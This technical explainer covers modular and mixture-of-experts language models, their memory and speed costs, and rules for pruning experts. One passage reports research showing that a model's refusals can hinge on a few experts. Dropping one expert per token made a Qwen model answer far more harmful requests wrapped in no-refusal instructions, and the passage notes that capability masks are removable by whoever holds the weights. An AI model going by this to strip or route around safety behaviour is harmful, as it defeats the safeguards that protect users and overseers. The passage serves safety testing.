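# Modular language models whose experts can be switched off or selected at inference time

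## How a language model can be built from parts that can be left out

A modular language model is a language model whose weights fall into separable groups, called modules, that an operator can load, leave out or switch off for a particular task, user or prompt. With all its modules switched on, it works as one general model. Leaving modules out can make the model cheaper to run, since a company that uses it only for code has little need for the weights used for biology or law. It can also let a developer control what the model can do. For example, most users might get a model without detailed virology, while a vetted laboratory gets the same model with the virology module switched on.

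Most of this work starts from the mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, which *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes as mainstream among models whose weights anyone can download. How a single layer works determines which parts of such a model an operator can remove and what breaks without them.

### From one network to many experts

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. It adds that real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and that training adjusts millions to trillions of numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, and people use the two terms loosely. Nearly all large models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, often dozens of them. Each token passes through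 the layers as a vector, which is a list of numbers.

Each layer does two things to that vector. First, attention brings in information from other tokens by computing a weighted sum over the token and those before it, with larger weights on the relevant ones, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, multiplying it by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying the result by another matrix. In the original transformer, the vector had 512 numbers and the hidden layer of the feed-forward network had 2,048, according to an earlier draft of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). The feed-forward network was therefore the larger part of the layer, with about 2.1 million weights compared with about 1 million in attention.

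Both components read the token's vector, compute an update and add it to the vector rather than replacing it. A component can therefore be left out, because it then contributes zero and everything after it still runs. The output may be worse, though, because the later layers were trained with that contribution present.

An MoE layer keeps attention as it is and replaces the single feed-forward network with a pool of them, called experts. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the best few. Some models add shared experts, which process every token whatever the router picks. With $x$ for the token's vector, $E_i$ for the experts and $W_r$ for the router's weights, the layer computes

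$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r x), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}_k} w_i\,E_i(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} E^{(s)}_j(x).$$

The softmax turns raw scores $z_i$ into positive numbers that sum to one, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The set $\mathcal{T}_k$ holds the $k$ experts with the highest $p_i$, and the second sum runs over the $n_s$ shared experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) sets each weight equal to the expert's probability, $w_i = p_i$. Other models rescale the probabilities so that the chosen experts' weights sum to one.

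In this example, a layer has four experts, $k=2$ and one shared expert, and each vector has only two numbers to keep the arithmetic short. The router gives one token the scores 1, −1, 2 and 0.

| Expert | Score | Probability | Rescaled weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | −1 | 0.032 | not chosen | not computed |
| 3 | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 | (1, 2) |
| 4 | 0 | 0.087 | not chosen | not computed |

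The router selects experts 3 and 1, which have the highest probabilities. Their probabilities sum to 0.881, and dividing each by that total gives the weights 0.731 and 0.269. The routed part of the output is 0.731 × (1, 2) + 0.269 × (4, 0), which is about (1.81, 1.46). If the shared expert produces (0.5, 0.5), the layer adds (2.31, 1.96) to the token's vector. Experts 2 and 4 are not run for this token, though the router may well select them for the next one.

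### Active and total parameters

This is why MoE models carry two sizes. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, write them, for $N$ routed experts of which $K$ run per token, as

$$P_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{always}} + N P_{\text{expert}}, \qquad P_{\text{active}} = P_{\text{always}} + K P_{\text{expert}},$$

where $P_{\text{always}}$ covers attention, the router, any shared experts and whatever else every token uses. With 128 experts and $K=4$, a token uses 3.125% of the experts but a larger share of the model, since it also passes through all the common parts.

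The gap between a model's total parameters and the parameters it uses per token has grown fast. Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, runs 2 of its 8 experts for each token and uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from 2026, runs 16 of 896 experts plus two shared ones, and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, under 4%. Experts make up most of such a model. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes a 360-billion-parameter design in which they hold roughly 97% of the weights. All the experts normally have to be in memory, including those a given token doesn't use, so an operator who could leave most of them out would save a great deal of memory.

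### Keeping the experts in use

A router left to itself tends to collapse. A few experts get most of the tokens, and the rest get so little practice that they never become useful, as *Sticky Routing* (2026) explains. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce alongside the error in predicting the next token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

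Here $f_i$ is the fraction of all assignments that went to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gave it. With four experts in perfect balance, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25 and the loss is 1. If every token were routed like the one in the table, experts 1 and 3 would each take half the assignments and the loss would be 4 × (0.5 × 0.237 + 0.5 × 0.644), about 1.76. Training would then lower the loss by shifting probability away from the busy experts.

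The penalty can miss imbalance, so counting the tokens assigned to each expert is a more reliable check than the loss. Suppose the router sends every token to experts 1 and 3 but by tiny margins, so that all four average probabilities stay close to 0.25. The loss is again about 1, the value for perfect balance, even though two experts are idle. Tao and colleagues call this kind of failure "Token Gerrymandering" and observed something similar while training a 48-layer model with 64 experts per layer. With a high coefficient on the penalty, the load-balancing loss fell by about 12%, but the worst imbalance, measured as the busiest expert's load divided by the average load, rose from 2.7 to 6.3 and the model got worse at predicting text. A second run from the same checkpoint, with a coefficient ten times smaller, kept improving and stayed balanced. They did not log the quantities needed to show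 that narrow margins were the cause.

An alternative to the penalty is to add a small bias to each expert's score before the selection, and to raise or lower that bias according to how much work the expert has recently had. Even so, *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) calls the penalty the dominant approach for large models.

Load balancing can also work against modularity. If a developer computes the load-balancing penalty over only a few documents at a time, it pushes the tokens of each document to spread over many experts. Experts are then hard to remove from the model, because even a narrow task uses nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues ran into this conflict when they tried to restrict each document to a limited pool of experts, so they balanced over a much larger set of documents instead.

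### The stages of training

A language model acquires its knowledge and its behaviour at different stages of training. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text. The next stage is mid-training. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for a phase that is shorter than pretraining and uses more specialised data, such as code and mathematics, still mixed with general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its purpose as strengthening chosen abilities without losing the general ones.

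Supervised finetuning then trains the model on example requests with good responses, so that it follows instructions and formats its answers properly. Developers commonly teach the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, for instance because a program has checked that a sum is right. Developers usually call these two stages post-training.

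The division matters because knowledge and behaviour may not be stored in the same weights. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) built a model from separately trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, all using the same attention layers. Earlier modular work had frozen the shared layers and trained only the feed-forward networks. That worked for pretraining but did markedly worse when they tried it in post-training, so they had to let the shared layers change as well. They guess that feed-forward networks capture knowledge well, but that new behaviour also requires changes in attention. If they are right, it may be easier to put knowledge of virology in a removable module than the behaviour of refusing requests.

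### Four meanings of "using fewer experts"

People use this phrase for at least four things, and they have little in common beyond the wording.

In ordinary routing, the case described above, the router picks $k$ experts for each token, as it did in training, and the whole model stays available.

Expert reduction lowers $k$ below the value the model was trained with. In the worked example, going from two experts to one leaves only expert 3. With rescaled weights, the layer's output changes from (2.31, 1.96) to (1.5, 2.5). In a model that does not rescale, the total weight on the routed experts also drops from 0.881 to 0.644, so the layer contributes less. Expert reduction always drops the experts with the lowest weights, which probably explains why mild reduction does little visible harm. Chen and colleagues used about two thirds of the usual number of experts in nine models and retained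 98.8% of the original performance on average. Performance falls abruptly with harsher cuts. With two experts instead of eight, one Qwen3 model kept only 13.5% of its score on mathematics and code. All the experts must stay in memory because a different token may be routed to any of them, as *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) notes about its own method.

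When keeping an expert subset, the operator loads only the experts that a task seems to need, and the router still chooses $k$ of those for each token. If the subset contains experts 1, 2 and 4, our token loses expert 3, which carried nearly three quarters of its weight, and the router chooses 1 and 4 instead. If expert 4 produces (0, −2) for this token, the layer's output becomes about (3.42, −0.04), which is far from the original, although two experts still run and the amount of computation is unchanged. A subset therefore works well only if its experts suit the task. In ordinary MoE models the match is poor, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to experts often specialising in prepositions or punctuation, which occur in every subject. Expert pruning makes the same cut permanent, with the developer deleting experts from the trained model.

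Ablating a module means switching it off so that it contributes nothing, and here the purpose is to withhold a capability. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules next to an ordinary feed-forward network, one for each sensitive subject, and use no router at all. Their layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\},$$

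where $E_1$ is the large core network, always on, and the developer sets the other switches $m_i$ for each user or deployment. A virology module that is off stays off for every token. For this to withhold anything, training must have put the virology in that module and kept it out of the core, which is the hard part and the reason that Roland and colleagues control which weights each kind of training text may update.

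| Meaning | Memory | Computation per token | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routing | All experts loaded | $k$ experts run | All available |
| Expert reduction | Unchanged | Falls | None deleted, but answers can get worse |
| Expert subset | Falls | About the same | Out of reach if only the missing experts held it |
| Ablating a module | Falls only if the operator also unloads the module | Falls a little | The chosen subject goes, if training confined it to the module |

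### Two aims and one question

Expert reduction and expert subsets mostly serve to make deployment cheaper, so the smaller model should behave like the full one and lose as little knowledge as possible. Ablation is used for control, and it removes knowledge deliberately. Roland and colleagues frame the problem as one of access. The knowledge that helps to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge that helps to make a weapon, and a developer with a single indivisible model has to release both or neither. Training a separate model for each group of users would solve this, but each model would need a full training run.

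People who switch off modules to save money test whether useful abilities survive, while those who do it to restrict access test whether a dangerous ability comes back. It is easy to run either test without checking whether the reduced model still refuses what the full model refused. Each choice of which modules are on, called a configuration, is in effect a different model. Developers usually do their safety training and testing only on the configuration with every module on, which leaves open whether the others are also safe.

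There is no general reason to expect a model to keep refusing harmful requests when some of its experts are left out. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that refusal in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models can depend on a few experts and routers whose removal leaves accuracy largely intact. They also tested a Qwen model on harmful requests wrapped in instructions not to refuse. Reducing the number of experts per token from four to three raised the share of requests it answered from 46.6% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by less than two points. However, two of the seven models in their main comparison became safer.

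Morrison and colleagues built a model that keeps its safety training in a separate expert. With every expert except that one, the model scored 74.9 on their safety tests, and adding the safety expert raised the score to 94.0. Its mathematics score barely changed, from 56.5 to 56.2.

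## What leaving parts out saves in memory, speed and serving cost

Leaving experts out mainly saves memory. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how many kinds of task one machine handles and how much it would cost to keep the other experts in cheaper memory or storage.

### The memory sum

The EMO model that Wang and colleagues trained has 14 billion parameters in total and 1 billion active. Each layer has 128 experts, of which 8 run for each token. (One of the 128 is a shared expert, but the sum can treat them all alike.) If $P_{\text{expert}}$ counts one expert from every layer, the equations for total and active parameters become, in billions,

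$$P_{\text{always}} + 128\,P_{\text{expert}} = 14, \qquad P_{\text{always}} + 8\,P_{\text{expert}} = 1.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $120\,P_{\text{expert}} = 13$, so each expert has about 0.11 billion parameters and the rest of the model has about 0.13 billion. A copy with 32 experts per layer has about 3.6 billion parameters, and a copy with 16 has about 1.9 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the 32-expert copy takes about 7 GB, compared with 28 GB for the full model. In EMO, accuracy falls by about one percentage point with 32 experts and three with 16.

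All these figures are approximate because the published sizes are rounded. If the active size were 1.4 billion, the common part would be 0.56 billion, four times the estimate above. The 32-expert copy would still need only 3.9 billion, so rounding affects the memory estimate much less than it affects the estimated split between the common part and the experts.

*The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the memory used for weights from the memory used for the data that attention stores about the text so far, which grows with every token. Leaving experts out reduces only the memory for weights, so the percentage of total memory saved falls as a conversation gets longer.

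The memory saved also depends on how many bits each weight takes. In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) estimate that keeping 16 of the 32 experts in each layer of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, saves about 4.7 GiB, or 37% of the memory used on the graphics processor (GPU). Keeping 8 saves 55%. Experts hold over 96% of the model's parameters, so halving them would save about 48% if every parameter took the same space. The estimate is lower, probably because the model stores its experts in about 4 bits per weight and its other parts in more.

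### When a subset also saves time

Each token uses 1 billion parameters in both the full EMO model and its 32-expert copy, so leaving out experts does not reduce the arithmetic per token.

Speed is a slightly different matter, because a GPU that is generating text spends most of its time fetching weights from its memory. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, model the time for one MoE layer as

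$$t = b\,T + a\,B\,k.$$

Servers usually process requests in batches, and $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch, one from each request. $T$ is the number of different experts the batch needs, $b$ is the time to fetch one expert, and $a$ is the time one expert takes to process one token. Once the GPU has fetched an expert, using it for a second token takes almost no extra time, so the first term, the time spent fetching experts, dominates at moderate batch sizes.

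With a single user, $T$ is 8 whether the machine holds 128 experts or 32, and the subset brings no gain in speed if the full model already fits. In a batch, $T$ grows quickly. If every token picks $k$ of $N$ experts at random, the expected number is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{B}\right).$$

For 128 experts, 8 per token and 16 tokens, the formula gives 82 experts. In *XShare*, Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues (2026) applied it to DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer. The formula predicts 57 experts for a batch of 8 and 163 for a batch of 32, close to what they measured.

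If all 16 requests concern one task and the server holds only that task's 32 experts, the same formula gives just under 32 instead of 82, so the GPU would fetch about 60% fewer expert weights per layer. The actual gain is probably smaller, because tokens from one task already share experts in the full model. The gain also disappears in very large batches. Oncescu and colleagues estimate that a Qwen3 model (one of the open models from the Chinese company Alibaba) needs about 1,600 tokens in a batch before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. A provider with that much traffic already uses every expert at every step, and each fetch serves many customers.

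An operator can get some of this speed without choosing a subset in advance. In the method of Oncescu and colleagues, each token keeps its few highest-scoring experts and fills its remaining places with experts the GPU has already fetched for other tokens in the batch. With 16 requests, this cut the time spent in MoE layers by 39% on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 15% on a 235-billion-parameter one. When the smaller model ran only each token's top three experts, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 80.4 to 51.2, but filling the remaining places brought it back to 80.0. All the experts stay in GPU memory, so the method saves time but not memory. *BASE* (2026) goes further and sets a fixed limit on how many experts the GPU may fetch for a batch.

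### Mixed requests use up the saving

The memory saving depends on a machine handling few kinds of task. Suppose one server takes requests for ten tasks, and each task uses its own subset of 32 of the 128 experts, drawn independently at random. The chance that one subset lacks a given expert is 0.75, and the chance that all ten lack it is $0.75^{10}$, about 0.056. The server therefore needs about $128 \times (1 - 0.056) \approx 121$ experts, nearly the full set.

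| Tasks on one server | Experts needed per layer | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 7 GB |
| 2 | 56 | 12 GB |
| 4 | 88 | 19 GB |
| 10 | 121 | 26 GB |
| Full model | 128 | 28 GB |

Real subsets usually overlap more than random ones, so these numbers are a rough upper limit. The limit isn't strict, since four subsets with no expert in common would already fill the server. The overlap depends on the subjects. In *Cacheable by Design?*, Suram (2026) recorded which experts a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used for general prose, code, mathematics and medical text. On a scale where 1 means identical use, the similarity among prose, mathematics and medicine was 0.33 to 0.42, while code scored only 0.11 to 0.16 against the others. Adding a coding assistant to a medical server would therefore take more memory than adding a general one. Training that separates experts by subject, as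 EMO's does, makes each subset more useful on its own but reduces the overlap between subsets, so a mixed server gains less.

An operator can avoid the problem by giving each task its own server. Ten servers with 7 GB each hold 70 GB of weights, more than twice the full model, so this makes sense only if the traffic needs several servers anyway. A milder option keeps every expert and changes only which GPU holds each one. *Serve MoE Models Better With Workload-Aware Expert Layouts* (Matar, 2026) reports that eight GPUs served 4.9% more tokens per second with layouts fitted to each workload than with the default. The figure comes from DriveNets, which sells networking for such clusters.

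### Keeping every expert in cheaper memory

An operator can also move the rarely used experts to slower memory instead of leaving them out. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, put the price of the fast memory on data-centre GPUs at about $30 per GB and that of ordinary main memory at about $3. The 96 experts outside EMO's 32-expert subset take up about 21 GB, which would cost roughly $620 in GPU memory and $62 in main memory.

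Their system keeps the routed experts in main memory and runs them on the CPU, while a consumer GPU handles attention. It generates 21.5 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 at its original precision, and 28 with the weights compressed to 4 bits. Cloud services commonly aim for at least 20, so the full model is fast enough for a single user without dropping anything. Serving several users at once is harder because each extra request brings in more experts.

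A disk is cheaper still and far slower. Suram's test machine reads about 448 GB per second from GPU memory, 50 from main memory and 2.4 from disk. When reading weights is the bottleneck, the speed is

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{\text{bytes read per second}}{\text{bytes needed per token}}.$$

A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters takes up 134 GB at 4 bits per weight and uses about 12 GB of those weights for each token. Reading all 12 GB from disk would take five seconds, or 0.2 tokens per second. Suram measured 0.13 tokens per second from a cold start and 0.44 once main memory had filled with recently used weights. Generating ten tokens per second from disk would require reading 120 GB per second, fifty times what the disk delivers. Batching eight requests raised the combined speed from 0.13 to 0.19 tokens per second, but batching 32 lowered it to 0.09 because the operating system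 kept swapping data in and out of memory.

Keeping recently used experts in fast memory helps because a token reuses the previous token's experts about twice as often as chance would predict. In a simulation on the 30-billion-parameter model, keeping 13% of the experts in fast memory served 66% of expert requests. Suram projects that this would bring the larger model to about 0.9 tokens per second. To reach ten tokens per second, about half the experts would have to be in fast memory.

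In *DeepInfer-Mac*, Li (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has about 750 billion parameters, on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. Only about 7.6 GiB of weights stay in memory, and the laptop reads experts from disk as the router selects them. Reading the next layer's likely experts in advance raised the speed by 21% but increased the amount of data read by 5%. Long prompts are still very slow to process because, although each generated token uses only 6 of 384 experts per layer, the many tokens of a prompt together use most of them. With a prompt of 3,764 tokens, the first word of the reply took 309 seconds to appear. Li also compressed the experts to between two and four bits per weight, but the tests did not establish how much this reduced quality.

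Lin and colleagues got much higher speeds by changing the model. Normally the disk sits idle until the router has chosen a layer's experts, and that choice depends on the previous layer's output. They trained small networks to predict the choice one token ahead. Most layers then use the prediction as the actual routing, so the experts loaded in advance are the ones the layer uses. They also cut the experts per token from eight to four, which by itself nearly doubled the speed on a smaller machine. With these changes, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model ran at about 20 tokens per second in about 3 GiB of memory. The same computer reached only 3.9 tokens per second with all the weights loaded, because they took up 18 of its 24 GB and left little room for anything else. The changed model needed extra training on about two million examples and averaged 3.9 points below the original on five benchmarks.

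| Measurement | Model | Where the experts are | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Hou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, original precision | Main memory | 21.5 |
| Suram | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Mostly disk | 0.44 |
| Li | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, about 750 billion | Disk | 0.21–0.72 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3.6, 35 billion, retrained | Disk | 20.4 |

Hobbyists have pushed the method further. Willison (2026) reports a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. *PagedMoE* (2026) reports that each token in that model uses only 7.55 billion of the 386.55 billion parameters in the routed experts.

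Plain streaming has a safety advantage over expert subsets because every token still gets the experts that the router picked, so the model answers and refuses as it did before. According to Suram, a rare input causes a delay but never a wrong answer. The advantage holds only while the routing and the weights stay the same. Lin and colleagues changed both, and a model altered that way needs its own safety tests, as a subset does.

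### Changing experts less often

Streaming is slow largely because models change experts so often. Shen and Henderson found that the set of active experts changed at 94% to 100% of tokens in three open models. They then trained gpt-oss-20b to change experts less often. A small controller in each layer holds a list of 16 allowed experts, which it either keeps or replaces at each token, and the router picks its usual four from that list. Training rewards the model for predicting text as the original does and applies a fixed penalty for every change of list, so the controller learns to change the list only when the expected benefit is larger than the penalty.

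On a mathematics test, the original router would have had to replace such a list of 16 experts at 59% of tokens, while the controller did so at 4%. With 24 layers, about one layer still changes its list at each token, loading up to 0.2 GiB of new experts. The table gives the accuracy in percent, alongside that of a simpler method that permanently keeps the 16 most-used experts.

| Test | Original | 16 most-used experts | Controller, 16 allowed | Controller, 8 allowed |
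|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 71.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 | 27.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.5 | 55.5 | 72.5 | 48.5 |
| MMMLU (the same in other languages) | 67.5 | 42.0 | 59.5 | 39.0 |

Each score is based on 200 questions and is uncertain by about six points either way. The controller's lead over the fixed set is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the controller's model also received extra training, which the fixed set did not. Halving the number of experts in memory still lowers the score by seven or eight points, which is a large loss for that saving, and with eight experts allowed the model is hardly usable.

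Training for stable routing from the start can also worsen a model's predictions. Suram trained small models of 137 million parameters with an added penalty for changing experts between neighbouring tokens. The penalty cut misses, where a needed expert is not in fast memory, by about 60%, but it worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%. No setting met the target, fixed in advance, of 30% fewer misses with perplexity at most 1% worse. Another version confined each subject to its own group of experts plus a few shared ones. Half the experts then covered 99% of what a subject needed, but perplexity was again about 3% worse. Suram notes that the penalty for changing experts barely worsened perplexity in a concurrent study of even smaller models trained on one kind of text, so its effect at full scale is uncertain.

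### Switching for each prompt

A server that holds the full model can change the expert subset for each prompt with a mask, which is a list of the experts that the router may use. The server sets the scores of all other experts to minus infinity, and the router chooses among the listed experts as usual.

Kalyanasundaram, Kadu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Conditioned Routing*, measured how much time and memory masking experts adds. To get a model to find several ways of solving the same problem, they ran four attempts side by side, each with a different mask, on a Qwen model with 40 layers and 256 experts per layer. The four masks have 4 × 40 × 256 = 40,960 entries, which take up 160 KiB at four bytes each and would take up 5 KiB at one bit each. Four masked attempts took 86.3 seconds per problem, compared with 84.5 for four ordinary ones, and peak memory was 66.10 GB compared with 65.82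 GB. The timing comes from only three problems with short answers, but the small difference is consistent with the small size of the masks. The memory figures also confirm that a mask by itself saves no memory, since all the experts stay loaded. Because the experts are still there, anyone who has the weights can remove the mask, so it can withhold a capability only while the operator controls the server.

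These masks switched off experts at random, regardless of the problem. When each attempt could use 184 of the 256 experts, 95.8% of answers were correct by one AI judge's count, about the same as without masks. With 136 experts, the figure fell to 52.8%.

To save memory as well, the operator has to load and unload weights, which takes time. EMO's 32-expert subset has about 7 GB of expert weights. At the speeds of Suram's machine, reading them takes about three seconds from disk and 0.14 seconds from main memory, or less if the old and new subsets share experts. A quarter of the 134 GB Qwen model would take 14 seconds from disk. An operator who runs one long coding session after another would hardly notice this delay, but in a chat service where consecutive prompts concern different subjects, loading could take longer than answering. Such a service would do better to keep the full model loaded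 and use masks, though this saves no memory.

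## Cutting an existing mixture-of-experts model down to the experts a task needs

The cheapest way to get a smaller model for one task is to take a finished MoE model and delete the experts that contribute least to that task. This needs no access to the original training data and often no further training. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, applied their method, EASY-EP, to DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 routed experts in each layer. It takes four steps:

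1. Collect 25 example requests from the task and let the full model answer them. The requests and answers together are the calibration set.
2. Run the calibration set through the model once. For each token, record which experts the router picks, what weights it gives them and what they output.
3. Turn these records into a score for each expert and rank the experts within each layer.
4. Keep the top 128 (or 64) in each layer and delete the others, along with their rows in the router.

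With half the experts removed, the model fits on one eight-GPU machine instead of two, and the same hardware produces about three times as much text.

After pruning, the router still picks its usual number of experts, so a token whose best expert was deleted gets the next best one. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, checked that a pruned model gives the same output as the full model with the deleted experts masked. An operator can therefore test a cut with a mask before deleting anything. Some methods handle a missing expert differently, for instance by substituting its average output. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) points out that comparisons between pruning methods often confuse the effect of how missing experts are handled with the effect of which experts are deleted.

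A pruned model's performance depends heavily on the calibration set. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the full DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.1. Half-size copies scored 79.2 when Dong and colleagues calibrated them with requests and answers, 66.0 with requests alone, 29.3 with mathematical pretraining text and zero with general web text.

### What each scoring rule measures

The rules use the router's weight $w_i(x)$ for expert $i$ on token $x$, and most also use the expert's output $E_i(x)$. Let $X$ be the set of all calibration tokens and $X_i$ the set of those the router sends to expert $i$.

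The simplest rule counts the tokens in $X_i$. Another uses the average routing probability, $\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X_i} w_i(x)$, which also reflects how much weight the expert gets. Both ignore the expert's output. An expert can have a large weight and still output such a short vector that removing it would hardly change the layer's output.

EASY-EP therefore multiplies the weight by the length of the output vector, and adds a factor for how much the token matters in that layer:

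$$S_i^{\text{EASY-EP}} = \sum_{x \in X_i} w_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert\,\bigl(1 - \cos(h, \tilde h)\bigr).$$

Here $h$ and $\tilde h$ are the token's vector before and after the routed experts' update, so tokens that the layer barely changes get little weight. With 64 experts left per layer, DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.8 on the same mathematics problems with the full formula, 65.3 without the last factor, and 2.7 with the routing weights alone.

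REAP, from Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, uses the same product of weight and length but averages it over the tokens that use the expert:

$$S_i^{\text{REAP}} = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} w_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert.$$

A sum favours experts that many tokens use, while an average helps keep an expert that few tokens use but that contributes a lot when they do. In this example, each expert's weight and output length are the same for every token that uses it.

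| Expert | Tokens | Weight | Output length | Sum of weight × length | REAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.3 | 1 | 18 | 0.3 |
| B | 30 | 0.4 | 2 | 24 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 15 | 3.0 |

If one expert has to be removed, counting tokens, averaging routing probabilities and summing contributions would all remove C. REAP ranks C first and would remove A. The better choice depends on whether C's five tokens were rare but essential to the task or irrelevant to it, which the table doesn't show.

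Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, object that the size of an expert's contribution poorly predicts the damage from deleting that expert, because the remaining experts may compensate. Suppose a token goes to three equally weighted experts whose outputs are the single numbers 8, 3 and 10. The layer's output is their average, 7. Deleting the 8 changes the average to 6.5, deleting the 3 changes it to 9, and deleting the 10 changes it to 5.5. A rule based on output size deletes the 3, which shifts the result by 2, although deleting the 8 would shift it by only 0.5. If the third output is −10 instead, deleting the 3 does the least harm, but the weights and sizes are the same as before, so no rule that uses only those can get both cases right.

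RAZOR computes the shift directly. With $c$ for the combined output of the chosen experts and $r$ for the expert that would take the vacant place, the damage from deleting expert $i$ at one token is

$$\delta_i = \frac{\lVert w_i(E_i - c) - w_r(E_r - c)\rVert}{1 - w_i + w_r}.$$

The score is the root mean square of $\delta_i$ over $X_i$, which weights occasional large damage more heavily. The formula is exact for deleting one expert in one layer. Real pruning deletes dozens of experts per layer, possibly including the replacement $r$, so the score only estimates the damage from the whole cut.

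Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026), in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, argue that rules like these miss dependencies between layers. Their method, MAESTRO, lets the model generate 100 tokens per calibration text and counts how often a token goes from one expert to another in the next layer. It converts these counts to transition probabilities $P$, linking the last layer back to the first, and scores each expert by its long-run share of visits $\pi$, which satisfies $\pi^\top P = \pi^\top$. Ordinary visit counts already satisfy this equation, apart from small effects at the ends of texts, because each token that uses an expert adds $k$ moves into it and $k$ moves out of it. The benefit may therefore come mostly from counting on text the model generates. When Goel and colleagues left out the generated text, a pruned gpt-oss-20b kept 97.8% of its original performance instead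 of 98.9%.

### Scores before and after

The table gives results for several models, on scales from 0 to 100. None of these models had any finetuning after the cut.

| Model | Rule | Test | Full model | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | EASY-EP | Average of 8 tests | 67.2 | – | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | EASY-EP | Average of 8 tests | 54.1 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion | REAP | Writing code | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
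| Kimi-K2, 1 trillion | REAP | Writing code | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Kimi-K2, 1 trillion | REAP | Using tools | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | REAP | Average of 9 tasks | 61.6 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | RAZOR | Average of 9 tasks | 61.6 | 62.1 | 58.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | REAP | Average of 9 tasks | 44.8 | 42.4 | 34.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | RAZOR | Average of 9 tasks | 44.8 | 44.5 | 40.1 |

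The EASY-EP rows look better than the RAZOR rows partly because the test was easier. Dong and colleagues made a separate copy of the model for each subject and tested each copy on its own subject, while Song and Zheng tested a single copy on everything. When Dong and colleagues made one copy of DeepSeek-R1 with half the experts for all the subjects, the average fell to 61.5. Halving the experts can therefore leave scores almost unchanged for one subject but lower them by several points for a general model. Removing three quarters lowers scores substantially even for one subject, with DeepSeek-R1 falling to 45.2.

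No single rule for choosing which experts to keep is best for every model. Jha pruned two models for coding and found that REAP beat average routing probability by 2.4 points on Qwen3.6 but lost to it by 12.8 points on Google's Gemma 4. At half size, rules based on output length and rules based on routing had only 56% to 64% of their chosen experts in common. A developer has to test several rules on their own model and task, because lower perplexity doesn't always mean better task performance. The Qwen3.6 copy with a quarter of its experts had lower perplexity on code than the copy with three eighths, but solved seven percentage points fewer problems.

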